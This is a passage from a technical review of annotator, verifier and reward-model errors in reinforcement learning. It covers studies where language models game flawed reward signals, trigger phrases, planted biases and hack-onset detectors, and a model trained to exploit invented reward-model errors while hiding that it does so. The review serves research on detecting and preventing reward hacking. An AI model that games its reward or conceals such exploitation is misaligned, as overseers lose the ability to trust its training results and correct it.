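Tien and colleagues also simulated a labeller that makes more errors when two trajectories are closer in true return. It mislabelled under 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the trained agents' performance fell sharply, and a larger noisy dataset seemed to reduce it further. This is hard to reconcile with the Atari experiments, where Ibarz and colleagues estimated that human labellers made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. When they added errors at those rates to programmed labels, performance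 fell only slightly in most games, though it fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge. The timing of the labels probably explains some of the difference. The Atari labellers kept judging the agent's latest behaviour, whereas Tien and colleagues finished training their annotators before the agents started learning.

### Programmed and human labellers

All of the Tien labels, and most of the Atari ones, came from a program that compared true returns. Programmed labels are cheap, and they also make a bad result easier to explain. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a poor game score:

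1. The annotator does not fit its data.
2. The agent does not maximise the annotator's reward.
3. The labeller makes mistakes.
4. The labeller wants something other than what the game scores.

An accurate program rules out the last two, mistakes and different goals. To tell these apart, Ibarz and colleagues compared the human-labelled runs with runs on programmed labels that contained a known share of random errors. The list leaves out an annotator that fits its data but is wrong elsewhere, as in Reacher. They treat that case separately, under reward hacking, and study it by retraining agents on a finished annotator.

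The human labellers were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning, who were told to judge only what they could see in the clips. Their labels produced better agents than the program's labels only in BeamRider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, penalising deaths made the agent passive. The labellers also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped it in "reward pits" of repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Q\*bert, where the player colours tiles by hopping on them, their labels did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, but this mattered little over longer stretches.

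A labeller whose goal differs from the score can also help the agent learn. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned much better than it did from programmed labels. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which gave the agent a signal well before it passed one. A human-labelled run can therefore beat the control even if the annotator makes errors.

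*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of human and synthetic labellers. They taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs, the last at step 190,000.

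In the first round, the crowd and the program labelled the same clips, and every task used those clips. They gave the same label to 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the disagreement came from ties, which the crowd often declared and the program never did. Metcalf and colleagues then trained agents briefly on each set of labels and divided their returns by those of an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the crowd's labels did better, scoring 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running.

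After the last round of labels, the order had reversed. The agents trained on programmed labels averaged 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 on the three tasks, compared with 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 for those trained on the crowd's labels. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide the agent once its behaviour is close to the target. The robot that was supposed to learn to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times.

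Agreement among the people was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. It was lowest in the first round, when their labels were most useful, and highest in the last rounds. Selecting the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement did not consistently help either. For walking, the result was 0.56 with those pairs, compared with 0.87 with randomly chosen pairs.

Experimenters who use programmed labels tend to underestimate how badly a human-trained annotator performs late in training, when the agent is good and the clips differ only slightly.

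### Random noise and systematic error

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how many errors an annotator can make before it ruins the agent. The closest experiments replace the annotator with a verifier, a program or model that marks a language model's answer right (1) or wrong (0).

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, with unit tests as the true reward. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with probability $p$ they inverted every test result for the whole group. Average reward on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the noise-free 0.890 at every rate they tried up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than those gaps; at 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the noise-free result to 1.8 points better. At 40% noise, performance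 dropped substantially.

Part of the explanation is algebra. The training method scores each answer by its *advantage*, the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Inverting the rewards to 0, 1, 1 and 1 exactly reverses the signs. With $A$ for the correct advantages, the average signal is

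$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise the model still receives, on average, 60% of the correct signal in the right direction, and the signal reaches zero only at 50%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises random noise by a similar quantity, the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For symmetric flips with probability $p$, this is also $1-2p$.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and gave the verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect verifier and 82.2% with one that accepted a random half of all wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 69.2% when the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, to 64.3% when it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and to 0.6% when the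 word was "python".

The two keywords did very different damage because only "python" changed how the model did the sum. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. Once every answer earns the full reward, all advantages are zero, so the model stops learning but keeps the skill it has. With "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, so training reinforced a method that gets the sum wrong.

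Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of the answer $y$ under the true reward, and the average covers only answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

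| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases are about equally bad signs, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions over and over. The rarer phrase disappeared before it received enough reward to become more frequent.

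How often the trigger appears at the start therefore matters, but the verifier's overall error rate at that point does not fully explain the outcome. In another run, the verifier accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the models did worse than with the full range, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. The same flaw can also affect one model and not another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

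Rejecting good answers did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later.

The two papers are compatible if we distinguish random errors from persistent ones. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to exploit them, and they say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. Another result in their paper hints at what such blind spots do. When a small language model replaced the unit tests as verifier, the rewards it gave kept rising while the true reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined. With a larger verifier the peak was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. These were single runs, and they do not claim to have identified a particular exploit.

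Persistent errors don't always cause harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that always accept certain wrong programs. These errors are tied to the task, unlike a phrase that the model can add anywhere. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that such leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on held-out tests. They conclude that the damage depends mostly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

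A trained annotator is a systematic verifier. Once its weights are fixed, it gives the same observation the same reward every time, so even random mistakes in its training labels become fixed errors that an agent can exploit repeatedly. Human labelling mistakes are often not random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated labellers whose errors depend on the clips, for example with more errors when two clips look alike. A leading method for filtering out bad labels did much worse in some of these settings than with uniform noise, and methods with no filter beat it in most of them. On a walking robot, however, errors tied to the force of the movements were slightly easier to handle than uniform ones.

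A direct test would hold the error rate fixed and change only whether the errors persist. Egashira and colleagues come close with a verifier that accepts the word "python" only some of the time. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, where correct arithmetic earned more reward than the keyword, the model stopped exploiting the verifier and learned almost normally.

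## Planting a known flaw in the annotator

Nobody has a list of an ordinary annotator's errors, so when the true score falls, the experimenter must work out which errors the agent was exploiting and when it began. Some errors are hard to guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to search for errors in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours answers with redundant spacing.

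An experimenter who plants a flaw knows which behaviour to count from the first training step, and can repeat the run without the flaw as a control. But the test is less realistic, because a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. It may be easier if it gives a large reward for something simple, and harder if the agent rarely does the thing that earns the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* lets a coding model rewrite its own tests, but stresses that this access is meant to make hacking observable and that production systems don't usually work this way.

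### Spoiling the data or adding a bonus

One way to plant a flaw is to contaminate the annotator's training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) does this with a sycophantic phrase, which becomes a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also injects sycophancy, and compares the result with a reward model trained on the clean data. At the worst mismatch between training and test data, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly below the 49% from random scores. Contaminating the data resembles the way natural biases arise, but the experimenter controls only the data and still has to measure how much reward the trained model gives for the phrase.

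Adding the bias directly to the reward avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues do this in CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which they released in June 2026. In rubric-based training, a language model called the judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. CHERRL uses two judges. The clean judge gives the answer $y$ an ordinary score $c(y)$ between 0 and 1. The biased judge looks only for the planted feature and returns $b(y)=1$ if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The agent trains on

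$$\hat r(y)=c(y)+\alpha\, b(y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is a lot. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it contains the feature, more than a perfect answer without it.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run:

- The lexical bias rewards particular words or stock phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free".
- The tone bias rewards blessings and similar warm closing remarks.
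- The self-praise bias rewards answers that commend themselves.
- The format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure.

They tested each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. In six of the eight settings, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, the agent never exploited the bias.

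### Dating the onset

Reading the start of hacking off a noisy curve by eye is not reproducible, so Wang and colleagues combine two signals. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score at step $t$. Because the two differ only by the bonus, the gap is simply the size of the bonus times the share of answers that earned it:

$$G(t)=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(\hat r_i-c_i\big)=\alpha\times\text{(share of answers with the bonus)}$$

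Here $N_t$ is the number of answers at that step. If 20% of answers earn a bonus of 0.5, the gap is 0.10.

The other signal is how often the shortcut appears among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. A fixed set of text patterns, separate from the biased judge, detects the shortcut. This rate overstates how common the shortcut is among all answers, because the bonus lowers the clean score needed to enter the group from 0.99 to 0.49.

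Wang and colleagues smooth the gap and the prevalence over five steps, then find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 combinations of thresholds, with gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and prevalence thresholds from 15 to 30%. They take the most frequent step as the onset, and the earliest and latest steps as an interval around it.

| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
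|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A narrow interval means the shortcut took over abruptly, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The format bias spread slowly, and its onset could reasonably be placed anywhere in a 142-step interval. To check whether people can see the shortcuts, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from four of the runs without knowing which training step each came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the 120.

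An onset defined this way is when the agent starts using the shortcut. The experimenter also needs the clean score to tell whether the answers got worse, since an answer can say "feel free" and still give good medical advice.

### Why some flaws take longer to find

The odds ratio in the table measures how closely each shortcut went along with good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Let $B$ mean that an answer contains the shortcut and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5. Then

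$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid T)\big)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\big)}$$

Suppose the shortcut appears in 10 of 100 successful answers and 20 of 100 failed ones. The odds of the shortcut are 10/90 = 0.11 in successful answers and 20/80 = 0.25 in failed ones, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the shortcut is a sign of poor work, while a ratio above 1 would make it a sign of good work.

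Within each dataset, onset came later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces everything in a good answer, so a shortcut that often appears in good answers spreads before the agent has learned anything about the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, which hindered its spread.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and reruns with other bonus sizes weaken it. Wang and colleagues report that the relationship holds at every size they tried. Yet with a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) and a much earlier onset (133 against 316). With a bonus of 1.0, it again had the lower ratio (0.87 against 0.95) and the earlier onset (70 against 262). The size of the bonus matters too, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 roughly halved the time the agent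 took to find the lexical bias.

The odds ratio also does not measure how often the agent produces the shortcut. Wang and colleagues think hacking did not occur in two settings because the shortcut was rare there. Instruction-following answers seldom end in a blessing, and medical answers seldom have a rigid structure. They did not test this by training for longer.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give direct evidence that the frequency of a behaviour before training matters. They used flaws the judges already had and planted the exploiting behaviour in the agent, a small model that answered mathematics problems. The judges decided whether its answers were correct, and a hidden exact checker supplied the true reward. Some judges accept certain empty or meaningless answers as correct, but the model hardly ever wrote them. Of 174,760 responses sampled before training,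 only 19 fell into any of the 14 known patterns, and control runs from this starting point showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed the patterns into the model's fine-tuning data at different rates.

They predicted which pattern the agent would exploit first by its *exposure*, the rate at which the agent produces the pattern times the rate at which the judge accepts it. For example, if a pattern makes up 4% of answers and the judge accepts half of them, then 2% of all answers earn a false reward. If another pattern makes up only 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of them, the figure is 0.9%, so the agent should exploit the first pattern first even though the judge accepts it less often. The agent exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one that the judge accepted most often came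 first in only six.

In those runs the planted patterns made up an unnaturally high share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. But exposure also identified the first pattern in six further runs, where two patterns together made up no more than 3.8% of the examples. All of these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so a false reward stands out more from its group.

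Before training, an experimenter can sample the starting agent and count how often it shows the behaviour that the planted flaw rewards. If it almost never does, the agent may fail to exploit the flaw only because it never tried that behaviour during training.

How quickly the shortcut spreads after onset seems to depend on how reliably the model can already produce the planted feature. Wang and colleagues explicitly prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. In training, the lexical shortcut on HealthBench rose from 20 to 60% prevalence in 18 steps. The format shortcut took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30%, and a larger bonus did not speed it up.

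### The damage, and the judge behind the clean score

Wang and colleagues used separate benchmarks to test whether the models had become worse. They tested the VerInstruct models on IFBench, whose instructions can be checked by a program. The original model scored 31.7, and training on the clean judge alone raised this to 33.3. The models that had exploited the lexical and format biases scored 27.3 and the self-praising one scored 23.7, so all three did worse than before training.

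On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the lexical bias raised it only to 44.4, and training with the tone bias only to 43.2. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Comparing only the scores before and after training would show the harm from self-praise but miss the harm from the other two biases, so the experiment needs a control run without the bonus.

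A general benchmark could fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model used for comparison favors some of the same features that the planted bias rewards.

The same worry applies to CHERRL's clean score. The clean judge is a language model with natural biases, and "clean" means only that nobody has added a bonus to it, so it is in effect a gold reward model. Two of the researchers checked it by scoring answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is about as large as the gaps used to date the onset. Random differences largely cancel out over many answers, but a systematic preference for, say, long answers would not.

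If the agent found such a natural error, the clean score and the proxy reward would rise together and the gap between them would stay the same. CHERRL can show when the agent starts exploiting the planted bias, but it cannot rule out that the agent is exploiting other biases too. Using an exact checker to compute $c(y)$ would remove this weakness, but it would also exclude the open-ended tasks that CHERRL was built for.

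### Finding the onset from training logs

Known onsets make it possible to grade detectors. Wang and colleagues built one called RHDA, a language-model agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers and guesses at a shortcut. It then counts how often that shortcut appears at intermediate steps and searches more finely where the count starts to rise.

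Across the six runs with hacking, the best version missed the onsets by a total of 120 steps. Of these, 82 came from the slow format run, where its estimate was still inside the interval. The same underlying model, used as a general coding agent without RHDA's tools and procedure, was off by 198 steps. Simpler monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They found nothing in three of the six runs, and showing them the reward did not help.

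The search procedure matters because hacking is easy to see late in training, but its onset is harder to find. In an exploratory run with another model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the hacking but put the onset of the VerInstruct lexical bias at step 631, when the shortcut was already pervasive, instead of step 116.

A detector can also find roughly when hacking starts but misidentify the behavior. One version of RHDA placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step early, but described it as a formatting template. Because all six logs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure how often detectors raise false alarms. The two runs in which the agent ignored the planted bias would have been a natural test for this.

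### Fifty-two errors, five of them held out

In CHERRL, the agent can learn about the planted flaw only by receiving the bonus. If the shortcut becomes more common, training has reinforced that one behaviour. The experiment cannot show whether the agent would also act on an error that had never brought it any reward.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. They first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python code, and penalising health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

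The training had three stages. First, the model trained on 522,670 synthetic documents, including articles, memos and chat logs, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the errors. On a multiple-choice test about this material, it gave the right answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. In the second stage, the model trained on about 74,000 example answers, of which about 41,000 exploited at least one of 47 chosen errors. On average, the examples exploited each of the 47 in 31% of the cases where it could have applied. Marks and colleagues removed every conversation that a language-model classifier flagged as one where any of the other five errors could have applied.

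The third stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. Another language model checked which of the 47 errors an answer exploited, and the answer earned a reward for each one. Answers that mentioned reward-model errors got a large penalty, which trained the model to hide that it was exploiting them. Marks and colleagues left out a real reward model because real ones penalise answers that exploit these invented errors. As a result, nothing in the reward kept the answers sensible, and longer training made them increasingly incoherent.

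The exploitation rate for each error is the share of answers that exploit it, counting only answers where it could apply. For the error involving chocolate in recipes, a recipe without chocolate is counted as not exploiting the error, and poems are excluded.

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
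| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour. Once training rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors, it began to exploit the others as well, although the simulated reward model gave it no reward for doing so. Two other ways of splitting the errors gave similar results.

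A leak could produce the same pattern, and Marks and colleagues found a few example answers that exploited a held-out error and that their filter had missed. So they trained a model without the documents. Its rate of exploiting the five held-out errors rose only from 17 to 20%, so the leaked examples alone cannot explain the increase. However, this model also learned the 47 trained errors less well, so the documents may have made leaked examples easier to learn from. In another run they skipped the example answers, and exploitation of the held-out errors still rose. Even in that run, an answer that happened to exploit both a trained error and a held-out one could earn a reward for the trained error.

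They also tested errors that appeared in none of the documents. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for needless code blocks, and then asked it a question about a different article. After training, the model adopted the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to mathematicians or academic reviewers. In December 2025, Anthropic published an open replication that put Llama 3.3 70B through the same three stages, and that model also generalised beyond the errors it had trained on.

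Acting on a held-out error is not, strictly speaking, exploitation, because it does not raise the proxy reward. But testing for it separates two kinds of agent that look identical on the trained flaws. One has learned a set of habits, and correcting the annotator on those points should remove the incentive for them. The other does whatever it has learned that reward models favour, and would keep acting on any flaw it read about. The test only works for agents that can learn about the annotator from something other than the reward, which rules out an Atari agent that sees only pixels.

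Patching one flaw can also fail simply because another already earns reward, even if the agent has no general tendency to exploit flaws. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the agent had exploited first and restarted training. The agent exploited a different pattern, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Marks and colleagues made their model to see whether people could discover its hidden objective. Three of four teams did, all with access to training data in which one document in 10,000 described the invented errors. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, the training data may never describe natural objectives, so the three successes may overstate how easy such a search would be. The wording of planted documents can also make the implanted information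 easier to find. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), asking models about their "surprising beliefs" effectively uncovered facts implanted through synthetic documents, because the documents had described those facts as surprising.

It is also unclear how much else the training changed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a deliberately altered model should remain about as capable as the original, since a damaged model reveals little about capable, naturally trained ones. According to its survey of earlier work, the 52-error study measured how often the planted behaviour occurred but not the model's general ability. General ability would have been worth measuring, since longer training made the answers incoherent.

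## Auditing the annotator before training

Before training any agent, an experimenter can look for an annotator's flaws, natural or planted, by comparing the true and proxy rewards of recorded trajectories. This takes minutes or hours and doesn't involve a learning algorithm, which could fail for unrelated reasons. The audit's weakness is that someone has to choose which trajectories to compare.

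### Accuracy and selection error

*Selection error* is the share of trajectory pairs with different true rewards in which the proxy scores the worse trajectory higher, with ties counting as one half. Suppose four trajectories have true rewards of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and the annotator gives them 9, 7, 6 and 12.

| True rewards of the pair | Proxy rewards | Proxy prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 9 and 7 | the better one |
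| 10 and 5 | 9 and 6 | the better one |
| 8 and 5 | 7 and 6 | the better one |
| 10 and 0 | 9 and 12 | the worse one |
| 8 and 0 | 7 and 12 | the worse one |
| 5 and 0 | 6 and 12 | the worse one |

The proxy gets 3 of 6 pairs wrong, so the selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random. Without the last trajectory, only the first three pairs remain, and the proxy gets none of them wrong, so the selection error is 0. The correlation between true and proxy rewards also rises, from −0.56 with all four trajectories to 0.95 with the first three, even though the annotator is the same.

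Selection error can be low even when a large sample contains an exploit. Suppose the proxy ranks 99 ordinary trajectories correctly but places one worthless trajectory above them all. Then 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, a selection error of 2%, but an agent that maximises the proxy would choose the worthless trajectory.

Researchers more often report held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training data that the annotator gets right. If the labels follow the true reward and ties count one half, this is one minus the selection error. For language models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the comparison harder by showing the reward model one good answer and three bad ones, so that guessing scores 25%. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, covering factual accuracy, mathematics and safety among other areas. The best of more than 100 reward models scored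 84.1%. (It belongs to the same Skywork family as the model that favours redundant spacing.)

Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The scores were less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model could give significantly worse results if it was built on a language model from a different family than the model being trained.

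*R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate Qwen3-8B models in the same set-up. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models generally lead to better training results. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, three times each, with another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

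Their explanation is that accuracy weights every wrong pair equally, while training does not. In their simplified model, training changes an answer's probability in proportion to how often the language model already gives that answer, multiplied by how far its proxy reward is above or below the current average. An error on an answer rated below average usually has little effect, because the answer is becoming rarer anyway. An error on a very rare answer also has little effect, although the proof requires the answer to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

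Some annotator errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a much more common mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on these correct rewards first concentrates the model on the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a very long time. If the annotator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model learns the best answer without stalling first.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer's proxy reward is below the starting model's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4. An annotator's score also depends on the starting model, so an experimenter who changes that model has to repeat the audit.

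### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

Accuracy is measured on whole trajectories or answers, but in environments with many steps an experimenter can also compare the reward for each *transition*, meaning a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives every state a value $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward. Over a trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and a term for the end, which discounting shrinks towards zero.

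Tien and colleagues used a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed to ignore such differences. They describe it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The calculation has three steps.

1. Choose a distribution of transitions on which to compare the rewards, called the coverage distribution, for example by recording an agent that acts at random.
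2. Convert each reward function $R$ to a standard form that removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The capital letters in the second step are random draws. $A$ is a random action, and $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently of each other. To see that shaping disappears, take a reward that consists only of shaping, and let $m$ be the average of $\Phi$. The four terms of $C(R)$ are then

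$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)+\big(\gamma^2m-\gamma\Phi(s')\big)-\big(\gamma m-\Phi(s)\big)-\big(\gamma^2m-\gamma m\big)=0.$$

The third step removes differences of scale, since correlation ignores them. A distance of 0 means the standardised rewards agree perfectly on the covered transitions, and 1 means they are exactly opposed.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared two learned rewards and Mirage, a reward designed by hand as a trap, with the true reward, then trained agents on each. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

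| Reward | EPIC distance, random actions | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2, so both learned rewards worked well. Mirage looked better than either when coverage came from random actions or an expert, but it produced a terrible agent. Random movement seldom reaches the spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. Only the mixture of the two policies both got around the wall and strayed from the goal often enough to expose Mirage's flaw.

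The theory behind EPIC has the same dependence on coverage. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the proxy. Then

$$J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\hat\pi)\le\frac{16K\lVert r^*\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert r^*\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times a transition's share of the coverage is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given step. If $\hat\pi$ makes a certain transition half the time at some step, and it forms one in a thousand of the audited transitions, $K$ is at least 500. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is then at least 800,000 times the size of the reward, so a distance of 0.017 guarantees nothing useful. If the audit leaves out the transition altogether, no finite $K$ works.

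### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, which is a particular problem for learned rewards because the annotator then has to score transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. The annotator never trained on anything similar, so these scores are arbitrary. They still affect the distance, even though no agent could collect those rewards.

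Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the second step. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. From the transition's two states, $s$ and $s'$, it draws a random action $A$ and uses the model to sample what would follow: $S'$ after $s$, and $S''$ after $s'$. The standard form becomes

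$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

The experimenter then computes the correlation and distance as before. The transitions are now all physically possible, except perhaps those in the last term, which pairs a state one step after $s$ with a state one step after $s'$. These two states are usually close together, but the first may not be able to lead to the second.

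Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in a version of the Reacher arm task. The distances below use a coverage distribution generated by random actions.

| Environment and learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
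| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

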